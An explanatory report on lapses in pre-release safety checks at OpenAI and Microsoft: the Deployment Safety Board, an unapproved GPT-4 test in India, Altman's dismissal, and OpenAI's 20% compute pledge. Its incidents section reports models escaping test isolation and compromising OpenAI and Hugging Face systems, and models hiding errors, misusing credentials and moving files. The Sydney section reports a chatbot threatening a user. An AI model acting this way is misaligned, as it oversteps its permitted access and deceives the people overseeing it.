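# Safety-process lapses at frontier AI developers revealed by former board members and staff

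## How developers check a model before release, and who learns when a check is missed

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. In 2023 four companies founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Thurrott's *OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, and Anthropic Launch New AI Safety Group* gives the Forum's definition of a frontier model as a large-scale machine-learning model that exceeds the capabilities of the most advanced existing models and can perform a wide variety of tasks. A new model that meets this definition is not quite like any that people have used before, which is the main reason developers test each one before release.

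Since 2023, former directors, former employees and witnesses under oath have accused several developers, most often OpenAI, of skipping, shortening or under-resourcing pre-release safety tests. These accusations are hard to judge without knowing what the tests are and who could notice when one is missed.

In the early cases the checks were largely voluntary. Before an AI safety summit in late 2023, British officials asked leading companies to outline their policies in nine areas, according to the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023). Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta all published answers. The UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* adds that no one had to enact the processes officials had collected. A "required" step in this period therefore usually means one that a company had imposed on itself, promised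 in public or agreed with a partner.

### From training to release

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, is a good early example of how developers usually check a model before release, because OpenAI documented the process at length. According to the *GPT-4 System Card*, the model finished training in August 2022, and OpenAI then spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and revision before launch.

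Developers first run capability tests to find out what a model can do when someone tries hard to get results from it, including things they would rather it could not do, such as helping to build a weapon or break into a computer. Some of this testing is automated. OpenAI's staff wrote prompts meant to draw out hate speech, advice on self-harm and guidance on illegal acts, and measured how often successive versions of GPT-4 produced such content. The rest is "red teaming", in which people act as attackers and look for flaws.

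Many of the people who check a model come from outside the developer. OpenAI brought in more than 50 experts for GPT-4, in fields from chemistry and nuclear risk to law and education. It also gave early access to the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, which tested whether the model could copy itself and gather resources without human help and concluded that it probably could not yet. The center worked with early versions of GPT-4, and the other experts worked with early versions and precursors. The developer decides which version outside testers see and when they see it. Governments now test models too. ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing* describes Microsoft following its rivals in providing models for these tests.

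The developer then tries to reduce the risks found in testing. OpenAI retrained GPT-4 to refuse harmful requests and added filters. By the company's own measure, the final model was 82% less likely than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, to answer requests for disallowed content.

After testing, a review body inside the company typically reads the results and advises the executives, who decide whether to release the model. OpenAI set out its version of this process in its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. According to The Star's *OpenAI outlines AI safety plan, allowing board to reverse decisions* (2023), an advisory group reviews safety reports and sends them to the executives and the board of directors. The executives decide, and the board can reverse their decisions. In a later update on its commitments, OpenAI (2025) added that a board committee, announced in May 2024, oversees major releases.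 Microsoft sorts models by risk. According to its entry in the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, the company can release low- or medium-risk models with appropriate safeguards, but must put high- or critical-risk models through further review and mitigation first.

The last step is the system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's safety tests and their results. It is the only part of the release process that most outsiders see, and it need not record who approved the release. The GPT-4 card's chapter on preparing for deployment covers evaluation, changes to the model and safeguards around it. The chapter does not mention a vote or sign-off by any review board, although the card's acknowledgements thank Microsoft's safety teams for their partnership on safe deployment. Readers can learn from the card how GPT-4 handled requests for dangerous advice, but not whether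 the people who had to approve the model did so.

The process has since gained earlier steps. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, sets out separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release. Two months earlier, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards. These additions make sense, since a model can do damage before release, but they also create more steps that staff can miss at a stage customers don't see.

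### The Deployment Safety Board

GPT-4 also fell under the review of a joint Microsoft–OpenAI Deployment Safety Board (DSB), which Microsoft (2023) described in its response to the British government dated 26 October 2023. Microsoft had worked with OpenAI since 2019 and sold products built on its models. The companies established the board's processes in 2021, well before any law required a safety review, because they expected to need a thorough one before release.

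According to Microsoft, the two companies define capability thresholds together, and a model that crosses one should be reviewed before its first release or "downstream deployment", presumably its use in some further product. Teams prepare detailed papers for the board on how they identified, measured and managed the risks, drawing on adversarial testing and outside evaluations where appropriate. The review also covers the model's capabilities. Microsoft says it then does its own second review of the model as it will work inside a product. It reported that the joint process had covered several frontier models, including GPT-4.

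OpenAI answered the same request on the same day but described the board differently. OpenAI (2023) wrote that the board "approves decisions by either party" to deploy models above a certain capability threshold, and that GPT-4 was the first deployment to qualify. It added that the board deals only with deployment, not with earlier choices such as whether to train a model.

Both accounts can be true. If GPT-4 came first, either the rest of Microsoft's "several" models went through the process in the following months or Microsoft was counting more loosely; neither company named the models. The difference between reviewing and approving matters more, because a company could review a model late and still claim to have reviewed it. If the board must approve a deployment, launching before approval breaks the rule, however good the testing was. OpenAI's wording is stricter and binds both companies,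 which is relevant to the later dispute over a test of GPT-4 in India.

Neither description includes the board's thresholds, members' names, decision-making process or past decisions. (Microsoft later published thresholds of its own in the appendix to its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which covers weapons of mass destruction, offensive cyberoperations, advanced autonomy, loss of control and harmful manipulation.) Everything the public knew about the board came from the companies. *OpenAI-Microsoft partnership*, a forum post that tried to work out the relationship between the two firms, links to three sources on the board. Two are the October statements, and the third is Patel's interview with Microsoft's chief technology officer, *Microsoft CTO Kevin Scott on AI copilots, disagreeing with OpenAI* (2023), published on 23 May 2023. The post calls the details "opaque". If that interview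 was the first public mention of the board, its processes had existed for well over a year, and GPT-4 had been on the market for two months, before an outsider could have asked whether the board had met.

### OpenAI's directors in 2022

The Deployment Safety Board was separate from OpenAI's board of directors, which had much wider powers. The two are easy to confuse, and some later testimony adds to the confusion by calling the safety board OpenAI's own. In 2022 OpenAI was a nonprofit whose directors oversaw a for-profit company that built and sold the models. Sam Altman was both chief executive and a director. Most of the other directors had jobs elsewhere and relied heavily on Altman to tell them what the company was doing.

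In November 2023 OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman for not being candid with them, as GZERO Media's *OpenAI announces next model and new safety committee* recounts, and then took him back under pressure from staff and Microsoft. The dismissal exposed a weakness in the company's governance. The directors had the authority to ask whether a safety review had taken place, but they first had to know that one was due. The nonprofit remained above the business after a later restructuring. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI新任董事会高官：人类正在失去对AI系统控制，后果严重* (2026) describes the nonprofit's final control as existing "in theory".

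### Incidents, near misses and lapses

People use the word "incident" for several different things, and the cases are easier to follow with the meanings kept apart.

An incident is an event in which an AI system, or a failure to secure it, caused harm or a breach. In a clear case from 2026, OpenAI was running internal cybersecurity tests on models with reduced safeguards when the models got around the controls meant to isolate them. They compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems and systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as OpenAI acknowledges in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.

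Fried and Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that in September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six more cases of misbehaviour by its models and introduced a new internal process for reporting safety issues. All six involved unreleased models. Kanchwala wrote in *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework* that the behaviour included hiding errors, misusing credentials and moving files online. Both headlines call all six cases incidents, but any that harmed nobody and breached nothing would be near misses, which here means events that could have caused harm but did not.

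A safety-process lapse occurs when a developer's staff skip, shorten, under-resource or misreport a safety step that its rules or promises called for, whether or not harm follows. Lapses and incidents can occur together, but neither implies the other. A company may complete every check on its list and still suffer a breach because the checks were not good enough, or it may release a model without a review required by its rules and have nothing go wrong. All six of OpenAI's September disclosures were about what models had done, not about reviews that staff had skipped.

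### Four questions to ask of each case

1. Did a rule, a contract or a promise require the step?
2. Did the staff carry it out?
3. Did anyone write the failure down?
4. Did anyone report it to people outside the team?

Before GPT-4's launch, OpenAI recruited expert forecasters, who predicted that delaying the release by a further six months would reduce the danger of a race between developers. Nothing obliged OpenAI to act on the forecast, so launching without the extra delay would be a choice, perhaps a bad one, rather than a lapse. Some models did need approval from the Deployment Safety Board, but outsiders could not work out which ones because the companies did not publish the thresholds.

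Whether a developer has carried out a safety check is often a matter of degree. Staff can test an earlier version of the model than the one they release, or hold a review after the launch it should have preceded. The company can then truthfully report that the check took place, but people may still dispute whether it served its purpose.

The safety board's procedure requires papers only when a review goes ahead. If nobody starts the review, the omission is recorded only if an employee decides to write it down. That employee may well be the one who forgot the review or was in a hurry.

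The person outside the team who learns of a missed check can be an executive, a director, or someone at a partner company, a regulator or a news outlet. A report to one of them may never reach the others. In 2022, OpenAI's directors were outsiders in this sense to much of what happened in the company.

Suppose a developer releases a model without the required approval, and the model behaves well. Outsiders cannot detect the lapse by testing the model, because it is the same model it would have been if the board had met and approved it. The system card doesn't help either, since the tests it reports may all have taken place. The only difference is a missing approval in the company's files. Developers do not normally publish these approvals, so outsiders cannot distinguish a missing one from a confidential one. In *Our 2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025), for example, Microsoft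 stated that its oversight and review had covered every flagship model it added to its Azure OpenAI Service. That may well be right, but the public has almost nothing to check it against.

If a released model causes harm, outsiders have a reason to ask how it was checked beforehand. Otherwise, they can learn of a missed check only from someone who was there, or from another outsider with unusual access to the people who were.

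OpenAI began experimenting with outside access to its safety work in November 2026, when it announced that staff from four organisations would become "embedded assessors". Altman had promised in September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access", but the arrangement is much narrower, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of assessment, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list.

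The rule about that list of employees probably matters most for finding lapses. A remark about a skipped review would be likely to turn up in internal messages, and an assessor who can't see those depends on conversation. Apollo Research, one of the four organisations, has published its terms. If an employee who is not on the list approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance.

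## GPT-4 approvals, the test in India and the dismissal of OpenAI's chief executive, 2022 to 2024

In late 2022, Sam Altman reportedly told OpenAI's directors that the Deployment Safety Board had approved three changes to GPT-4 when it had approved only one. Around the same time, Microsoft tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India without the safety board's approval. The directors did not learn of either problem from Altman. They dismissed him a year later but did not mention either episode in public at the time.

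OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and began sharing it with outsiders the same month. *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?*, a first-hand account by an early tester from the company Waymark, describes the email that granted access. OpenAI encouraged testers to look beyond their existing uses for new features and products. This private preview came seven months before the public launch. Developers can release a model in several limited ways between a private preview and a public launch, and it isn't always obvious which of them should count as a deployment that needs approval.

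### Three enhancements and one approval

In March 2025, The Wall Street Journal published an excerpt from a book about OpenAI by Keach Hagey, one of its reporters. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of the excerpt, Altman told the directors in winter 2022 that the joint safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. This must have been at the end of the year, since OpenAI did not finish training the model until August. Helen Toner, a director who also worked on AI policy at Georgetown University, asked for the documents and found approval for only one of the three.

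If the account is right, Altman misreported a safety step, which is a lapse even if nothing else went wrong. That would not mean OpenAI released anything without approval. The safety board might still have been considering the other two enhancements, it might have rejected them, or nobody might have submitted them. Altman would have been lying if he knew the board had refused approval, but careless if he expected approval soon and spoke as if it had already been given. He may also have repeated what a colleague told him.

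Toner could catch the error because Altman had claimed three specific approvals, and a director can ask to see the document recording each one. If he had said only that the safety reviews were going well, she would have had no documents to ask for. But most directors take a chief executive's word on a point like this, and a part-time board cannot check everything it hears.

The evidence for this episode is reasonable but one-sided. Hagey relied on insiders, and Toner, who checked the documents, later voted to dismiss Altman. But the safety board's files would confirm or refute the story, so inventing it would be risky.

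### The test in India

Microsoft was testing a chatbot, code-named Sydney, in India well before GPT-4 existed. In a statement that Semafor published in February 2023, Microsoft said it had begun the tests in late 2020 with "earlier models". Mikhail Parakhin, Microsoft's chief executive for advertising and web services, wrote the same month that Sydney had run in several markets for a year. The Decoder's *Microsoft knew the Bing bot was a little weird* dated tests in India and Indonesia to November 2022.

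According to accounts that came out much later, Microsoft was using a version of GPT-4 in India by late 2022. It probably put the new model into the test it was already running. If so, it is easier to see how people could have missed the approval, because a team that swaps the model inside a two-year-old test may not think of the change as a launch, and so may not ask who must sign off.

The first public sign of trouble came from users. Mollman (2023) recounts in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* that on 23 November 2022 a user in India named Deepa Gupta posted a conversation with Sydney on Microsoft's support forum. The chatbot had turned hostile after Gupta compared it with a robot named Sofia. When Gupta threatened to report it, it answered that nobody would listen and that Gupta was "irrelevant and doomed". Another user wrote on the forum that Microsoft should either remove the bot or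 fix it completely. The Microsoft representative who replied did not seem to know what the chatbot was, and asked whether the post concerned Bing.

These posts are weak evidence of a lapse. Fortune, which published Mollman's article, could not confirm the replies were authentic, although they closely resembled ones that American users received a few months later. The posts also do not show which model produced the replies, because Microsoft had used the name Sydney for a chat feature whose underlying model changed over time. The date and tone of the replies fit GPT-4 but do not prove that Gupta was talking to it.

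Microsoft launched its new Bing chatbot to a limited group in February 2023. Within days Kevin Roose, a columnist at The New York Times, published a conversation in which the chatbot called itself Sydney and declared its love for him. Ben Schmidt, a vice-president at Nomic, an information cartography firm, then came across the November forum post, and the AI researcher Gary Marcus publicised it. Marcus wrote that he had at first thought the post was a hoax.

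When reporters asked Microsoft about Sydney, the company described how its tests began, with earlier models in late 2020. This may have been true, but the reporters were asking about a complaint from two years later, and most readers would have concluded that Gupta had used an older, cruder system. In mid-March, after OpenAI announced GPT-4, Microsoft confirmed that the new Bing had been running on it for five weeks, as Fortune (2023) reported. Microsoft's announcement was about the preview, and it left the impression that nobody had used GPT-4 through Bing before early February.

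Parakhin's response suggests that the complaints had not reached the people in charge. He wrote that there had been "literally zero negative feedback of this type", and later acknowledged that his team had apparently missed some cases. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that problems like the ones in his conversation "would be impossible to discover in the lab". This is a fair argument for testing a model on a small group of users before a large one, and perhaps the best defence of the India test. But such a test only helps if someone reads the results, and Gupta's post had been on Microsoft's forum for almost three months.

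Journalists writing about Sydney in February 2023 had no reason to ask about a missing approval, because the Deployment Safety Board does not seem to have been public knowledge yet. That October, Microsoft gave the British government a statement that listed GPT-4 among the models reviewed. The statement may well be accurate, because the board could have reviewed GPT-4 after the test in India started, but a British official reading it would have assumed that the review came before the public got the model.

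### From allegation to confirmation

The allegation became public in June 2024, when Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked in OpenAI's governance division, spoke to The New York Times. He helped organise a group of current and former staff who accused the company of recklessness and of using restrictive exit agreements to silence people. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* was critical of the specifics, noting that Kokotajlo made only one concrete complaint in the Times article, which was that some staff thought Microsoft had put a new version of GPT-4 into Bing before testing it properly. Microsoft denied this.

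Platformer's scepticism was reasonable given what was public at the time. Kokotajlo was relaying what other people believed about another company's product, and that company, Microsoft, said they were wrong. Microsoft later confirmed that it had run the test without the safety board's approval, though news accounts disagree on when it did so. The confirmation is the strongest evidence in the affair because Microsoft had already denied the charge and had nothing obvious to gain from changing its answer.

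The false denial may have been an honest mistake. A spokesperson asked about an eighteen-month-old test has to check with colleagues, and the people still in the relevant jobs may not know. That would also be worrying, because it would mean Microsoft could not quickly tell from its records whether a model had received a required approval before members of the public used it.

Kokotajlo disclosed the test in June 2024, about a year and a half after it took place in late 2022. By then GPT-4 had been on sale for over a year, OpenAI had moved on to newer models, and outsiders could no longer do anything about the test. The three enhancements took more than two years to be disclosed.

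OpenAI's directors learned of the test in India long before the public did, but only by chance. According to Windows Central's *Sam Altman's ouster as OpenAI CEO was reportedly a cocktail of deception*, which draws on Hagey's reporting, an employee told one of the independent directors, Tasha McCauley, about it after a board meeting. Altman had attended the meeting and had not mentioned it.

Neither Windows Central nor *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* establishes when Altman heard about the test. If he knew, he kept from his directors a breach of the main safety agreement with OpenAI's main partner. If he did not know, an employee knew about the breach before the chief executive did, and OpenAI had no working channel for passing such news upwards. The directors had good reason to be unhappy in either case, but calling Altman dishonest would be justified only if he knew.

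### Whether the missing approval mattered

Witnesses discussed the India test under oath in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit business. Musk co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, and his lawyers wanted to show that the company had drifted from its mission. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports the testimony of Rosie Campbell, who joined OpenAI in 2021 and worked on its AGI readiness team. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is OpenAI's term for the highly capable AI it aims to build.) Campbell left in 2024 after the company disbanded the team.

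Campbell testified that Microsoft deployed a version of GPT-4 in India through Bing before the Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it. She did not think the model posed a huge risk, but she thought OpenAI needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful" and that staff should be able to rely on people following the safety process.

Campbell's claim is modest, and its modesty makes it more believable, because she was testifying for the side that would have gained from a frightening story. She also agreed under cross-examination that OpenAI probably needed a great deal of money to pursue its goal, and that in her "speculative opinion" its approach to safety was better than that of xAI, Musk's AI company. The comparison with xAI may have helped OpenAI with the jury, but it is irrelevant to whether the India test had approval.

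The lapse was arguably minor. GPT-4 went on general sale a few months later, and the worst known harm to users in India was abuse from a chatbot, though the model behind Gupta's conversation may not have been GPT-4. The safety board's reviews may not have been very thorough either. In a recorded deposition that the jury watched the same month, Toner said there was no clear-cut way to test an AI model for safety, and described the board's methods as becoming "somewhat less slapdash" over time, according to Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge. If the early reviews were rough, skipping one may have made little difference to safety.

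This defence relies on hindsight. The safety board existed to judge how dangerous a model was before people used it, and a company that skips the review because the model seems harmless has made that judgment itself. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and a paid expert witness for Musk's side, made a similar point at the trial. He said that if something needs a safety review, the review has to happen, and "what matters is the process issue". By OpenAI's account, GPT-4 was the first deployment that needed the safety board's approval. The test in India was therefore among the first times the rule applied, and Microsoft did not follow it.

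The test in India appears to count as a "deployment", although it was limited. Microsoft has said that review should come before a model's first release, and the Bing users in India were members of the public rather than invited testers. Microsoft also confirmed that it lacked approval, which suggests that it accepts approval was needed.

Neither company has said how many people in India used GPT-4 during the test, which matters for judging the risk, or whether anyone investigated why the approval was missing. An investigation would matter more than the number of users because it could show whether Microsoft's staff forgot the rule, misunderstood it or chose to ignore it, and each would call for a different remedy. It would also show whether OpenAI, which had supplied the model, could have stopped the test.

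### The dismissal in November 2023

The directors did not act on either episode immediately. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, their distrust of Altman grew for several reasons. They were surprised to learn that he personally owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which had $175 million to invest in young AI companies. Altman said he did not benefit from it. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, told directors that she had doubts about his leadership. She, Toner and Ilya Sutskever, who was both chief scientist and a director, began to document what Altman did.

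Four of OpenAI's six directors voted on 16 November 2023 to dismiss Altman and make Murati interim chief executive: Toner, McCauley, Sutskever and Adam D'Angelo, the head of the question-and-answer site Quora. The other two directors were Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Brockman's account of the next day appears in Fortune (2023). The directors asked Altman to join a video call at noon, without Brockman, and Sutskever told him they were firing him. Sutskever called Brockman shortly afterwards to say he was off the board too, and Brockman resigned from the company that evening.

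The board said publicly that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the directors and that this had hindered their work. It gave no examples, and OpenAI declined to say what the lack of candour concerned. A few weeks later, The Star's *OpenAI’s Altman ouster was result of drawn-out tensions* (2023) cited unnamed people familiar with the directors' thinking, who described, still in general terms, months of worry about Altman's manoeuvring and about how open he was with the board.

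The directors explained little more inside the company than outside it. Murati and other executives gave them thirty minutes to explain the decision or resign, and threatened that the executive team would otherwise quit. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees, including Murati and Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave unless Altman returned. Staff also had a financial reason to want the crisis over, because a tender offer, in which investors buy shares from employees, was under way. McCauley testified in 2026 that the board gave in as staff sided with Altman and Microsoft worked to restore the status quo. Altman returned within days, and only one of the four directors who had voted against him, D'Angelo, kept his seat.

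*One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced* (Robison, 2023) reports that Toner, one of the directors, later said a company lawyer had tried to intimidate her after the dismissal. Altman's side was not confident. He asked Murati by text whether things were moving in a good or bad direction, and she replied "Sam this is very bad", according to Fortune (2026). The exchange later became a trial exhibit.

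It is still not entirely clear why the directors gave no examples. One likely reason is that specific charges might have exposed Murati, who had supplied part of their evidence and worked for Altman until the day they dismissed him. Lawyers may also have advised them to say little, as lawyers usually do when a company dismisses an executive.

Whatever the reason, the directors' silence delayed public knowledge of the India test. McCauley had already heard about the test, and it was a far better example than any the directors gave because it was specific, easy to understand and something Microsoft could have checked. Had they named it that November, it would have become public after about a year instead of a year and a half, and Microsoft would have had to answer while the whole industry was watching. But they would also have been accusing OpenAI's largest partner during a crisis, when another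 opponent would have hurt them most.

Directors are better placed than almost anyone to act on a missed safety check. OpenAI's directors knew about two lapses and used their legal power to remove the chief executive, but the public learned nothing about either lapse from the dismissal. A former researcher was the first to disclose the India test, and he was repeating what colleagues believed.

### Toner's account and the new board's reply

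Toner gave her first long account of the dismissal in late May 2024 on the podcast The TED AI Show. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) quotes her as saying that Altman had for years withheld information from the board, misrepresented what was happening at the company and in some cases lied outright. She said the board took a long time to act because he always had an innocent-sounding explanation. She rejected the popular theory that some technical advance had frightened the directors.

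Toner's best-known example was ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched in November 2022 without telling the board. She said, "we learned about ChatGPT on Twitter". Daily Journal reports that she repeated this in the deposition that jurors watched in 2026. She also testified that she had not been surprised, because she was used to the board not being well informed.

The ChatGPT story shows how little the directors knew, but it probably does not describe a safety-process lapse. ChatGPT came out months before GPT-4 and ran on an older model, so it presumably did not need the safety board's approval. It is also unclear whether any rule required Altman to tell the directors about a new product in advance. OpenAI seems to have had little idea how popular ChatGPT would become, and executives do not usually brief directors on every minor release. Still, a board meant to oversee the business on the public's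 behalf might have expected to hear about ChatGPT from the company first.

Fast Company's *The fog around OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s 2023 ouster* reports another of Toner's examples. She claimed that Altman had misled the board several times about the company's "formal safety processes", so that the directors could not tell how well those processes worked or what needed to change. She did not name the enhancements to GPT-4, but Hagey's account of them, published ten months later, closely matches her complaint, and they are probably one of the occasions she had in mind. Another may be a separate dispute about whether GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of the model, needed the safety board's approval.

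Toner's remaining examples concerned money and boardroom politics. She said that Altman had not told the directors he owned the Startup Fund, while presenting himself as an independent director with no financial interest in the company. She also said that he had lied to other directors to push her off the board after she co-wrote an October 2023 paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with that of its rival Anthropic. According to TechCrunch's report of the trial, Altman had falsely told another director that McCauley wanted Toner gone.

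Toner had lost a public fight with Altman, and Hetzner raises the possibility that resentment motivated her criticism. Her account has held up fairly well since then. McCauley testified that the directors did not have "a high degree of confidence at all" in the information they were getting. In a recording that the jury watched on 7 May 2026, a former director who had voted for the dismissal blamed Altman for a "toxic culture of lying" (Atkins, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told*). These witnesses were on the same side in 2023, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among strangers would be. But they were under oath, and Microsoft's confirmation of the India test independently supports them on that point.

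OpenAI answered Toner by citing an outside review. After Altman's return, the company had hired the law firm WilmerHale to examine his dismissal, and in March 2024 it published only a summary of the findings. According to the summary, the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust between Altman and the earlier board, and the directors had acted within their discretion, but Altman's conduct had not required them to remove him. When Toner spoke out in May, Bret Taylor, who chaired the new board, sent the podcast a statement, which appears in Entrepreneur India's *We Learnt About ChatGPT Launch on X*. Taylor wrote that he was disappointed that Toner kept returning to the subject. He added that the review had concluded that the dismissal was "not based on concerns regarding product safety or security", nor on the pace of development, the company's finances or its statements to investors, customers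 and partners.

WilmerHale's conclusion, as Taylor reports it, concerns the directors' motives and leaves open whether anything had gone wrong with safety. Toner largely agrees with it. She said that the directors could no longer believe Altman, including on some matters related to safety checks, but she did not say that they had fired him because GPT-4 was dangerous. A review could reach the conclusion Taylor described and also contain a full account of the India test and the missing approvals.

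OpenAI's summary does not make clear whether WilmerHale looked into those two episodes. Because OpenAI was its client, the firm would have had good access and could have asked for the same approval documents as Toner. If it did, its findings would probably settle whether Altman's statement about the three enhancements was a mistake or a lie. OpenAI published only the summary, so outsiders had to choose between a former director's word and the new board's account of a review they could not read.

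In an article for The Economist published shortly before the podcast, Toner and McCauley wrote that if any company could have governed itself safely, it would have been OpenAI, and that their experience had convinced them that "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". McCauley said much the same in court two years later, when she argued for stronger government regulation. The events of 2022 partly support them, because OpenAI and Microsoft had written a safety rule for themselves and Microsoft broke it at one of the first opportunities. It is less clear that profit was the reason. Microsoft was in a hurry to get a chatbot into Bing, but a team that did not realise a running test needed fresh approval could have made the same mistake with no money at stake. A law would prevent that kind of mistake only if someone checked that companies were complying.

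## OpenAI's pledge of 20% of its computing power to safety research, 2023 to 2024

In July 2023, OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to research on controlling AI systems more capable than humans. People who worked on that research later said that executives had given them far less and had turned down their requests for more. It is unclear whether OpenAI broke its promise, because the company never explained exactly how it would calculate the 20% or when researchers would receive it.

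OpenAI pledged compute, the computing power that developers use to train, run and study AI models. Most of it comes from graphics processing units (GPUs), expensive chips that a company's product teams and safety researchers compete for. A safety team without enough GPUs has to give up its larger experiments.

### The wording of the pledge

OpenAI made the pledge on 5 July 2023 in *Introducing Superalignment*, which announced a new team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, the company's head of alignment. Alignment is the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend. The usual methods depend on people judging a model's behaviour, and OpenAI expected them to fail once models became much smarter than their judges. The Superalignment team planned to build an automated researcher about as capable as a human one, then use "vast amounts of compute" to apply it to the problem. OpenAI aimed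 to solve the core technical challenges in four years.

OpenAI worded the pledge in two ways. In the opening paragraph, right after introducing the team, it wrote that it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, it promised the same share of the compute it had secured so far, to be used within four years, for the problem of aligning superintelligent AI. The first version sounds like a promise to the team, while the second commits the compute to a problem. OpenAI added that it expected many teams to contribute, although Superalignment was its "chief basic research bet".

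Both versions limit the pledge to compute "secured to date", meaning compute that OpenAI already had some claim to in July 2023. People discussing the pledge soon left out this limit. Leike wrote on Twitter that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). The South China Morning Post ran a headline about a fifth of OpenAI's compute power.

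### What 20% could mean

The missing words matter because developers' compute grows quickly. To illustrate with an invented growth rate, suppose OpenAI had secured an amount of compute C by July 2023, and uses C in the first year of the pledge, 2C in the second, 4C in the third and 8C in the fourth. The table shows the safety researchers' allocation under three readings of the pledge, with its share of that year's compute in brackets.

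| Year | All compute | 20% of C, spread evenly | 20% of C, mostly in year four | 20% of every year's compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | 0.05C (5%) | 0.01C (1%) | 0.2C (20%) |
| 2 | 2C | 0.05C (2.5%) | 0.01C (0.5%) | 0.4C (20%) |
| 3 | 4C | 0.05C (1.25%) | 0.01C (0.25%) | 0.8C (20%) |
| 4 | 8C | 0.05C (about 0.6%) | 0.17C (about 2.1%) | 1.6C (20%) |
| Total | 15C | 0.2C | 0.2C | 3C |

If OpenAI's annual compute starts at C and doubles each year, 20% of every year's compute over four years is 3C, fifteen times as much as a single allocation of 20% of C. If OpenAI spread the smaller amount evenly over the four years, its safety researchers would have about 0.6% of the company's compute in the fourth year, and OpenAI could still say it had kept its pledge.

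The word "secured" is also vague. It could mean only the chips OpenAI was running in July 2023, or it could include chips the company had ordered or booked for later years. If it included those later chips, C would be larger, perhaps much larger, and the gap between the readings would shrink.

### What the team received

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), published in Fortune on 21 May 2024, is the main account of what happened next. Six people familiar with the Superalignment team's work told Kahn that OpenAI never set aside the promised compute for the team, which instead received a much smaller amount through the company's ordinary budget. Executives reassessed that budget every quarter. Between budget meetings, researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute for new projects, but executives routinely rejected the Superalignment team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice-president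 of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati was among those who made the decisions. Neither replied to Fortune.

One of the six said that OpenAI never gave the team a clear way to calculate the 20%. The pledge might have meant 20% a year for four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and most of it in the fourth, so the team could not show that any particular refusal broke the promise.

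Kahn's sources agreed that the team never got anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. This is damaging, but less conclusive than it sounds, because the team existed for only ten months. If OpenAI had spread the 20% evenly over the pledge's four years, the team would have received about 4% of that compute in that time.

A more specific estimate came out in April 2026. *OpenAI #16*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a New Yorker article by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, in which four people who had worked on or closely with the team put its actual resources at between 1% and 2% of the company's compute. That would be well short of the 5% the team would have received in its first year under the even schedule in the illustration above. But it would be on track, or ahead, if OpenAI meant to provide most of the compute in year four.

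A researcher on the team also told the magazine that most of the team's compute was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. The researchers believed that OpenAI was keeping better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes. If they were right, even a count of GPU-hours would overstate how much computing power the team got, since an old chip does less work in an hour than a new one.

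The sources disagree about when the team's trouble getting computing power began. Five of Kahn's sources said it got worse after the fight over Altman's dismissal. Sutskever never returned to work, and the team lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its share. Another source said the problem had existed from the start. Both accounts may be true, but the second is worse for OpenAI because it rules out the boardroom crisis as the explanation for its failure to keep the pledge.

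While Sutskever was on the board, at least one director was well placed to know how much computing power the team was getting. When he left the board, the other directors lost that direct source of information.

None of these accounts includes a published budget, and the people who gave them mostly shared the team's point of view. Kahn's sources stayed anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their OpenAI shares, which the company's exit agreements threatened to take from critics. Still, the accounts are consistent. OODA Loop, summarising a separate report from the same week, describes a team member's complaint that OpenAI often denied requests for even a fraction of the promised compute. In written testimony to the US Senate that September, Saunders (2024), a former employee, stated that the team's leaders and many key researchers had resigned "after struggling to get the resources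 they needed". Misleading the Senate under his own name would have been much riskier for Saunders than misleading a newspaper anonymously.

In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a less powerful model successfully controlled a more powerful one. One of Kahn's sources said that the lack of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

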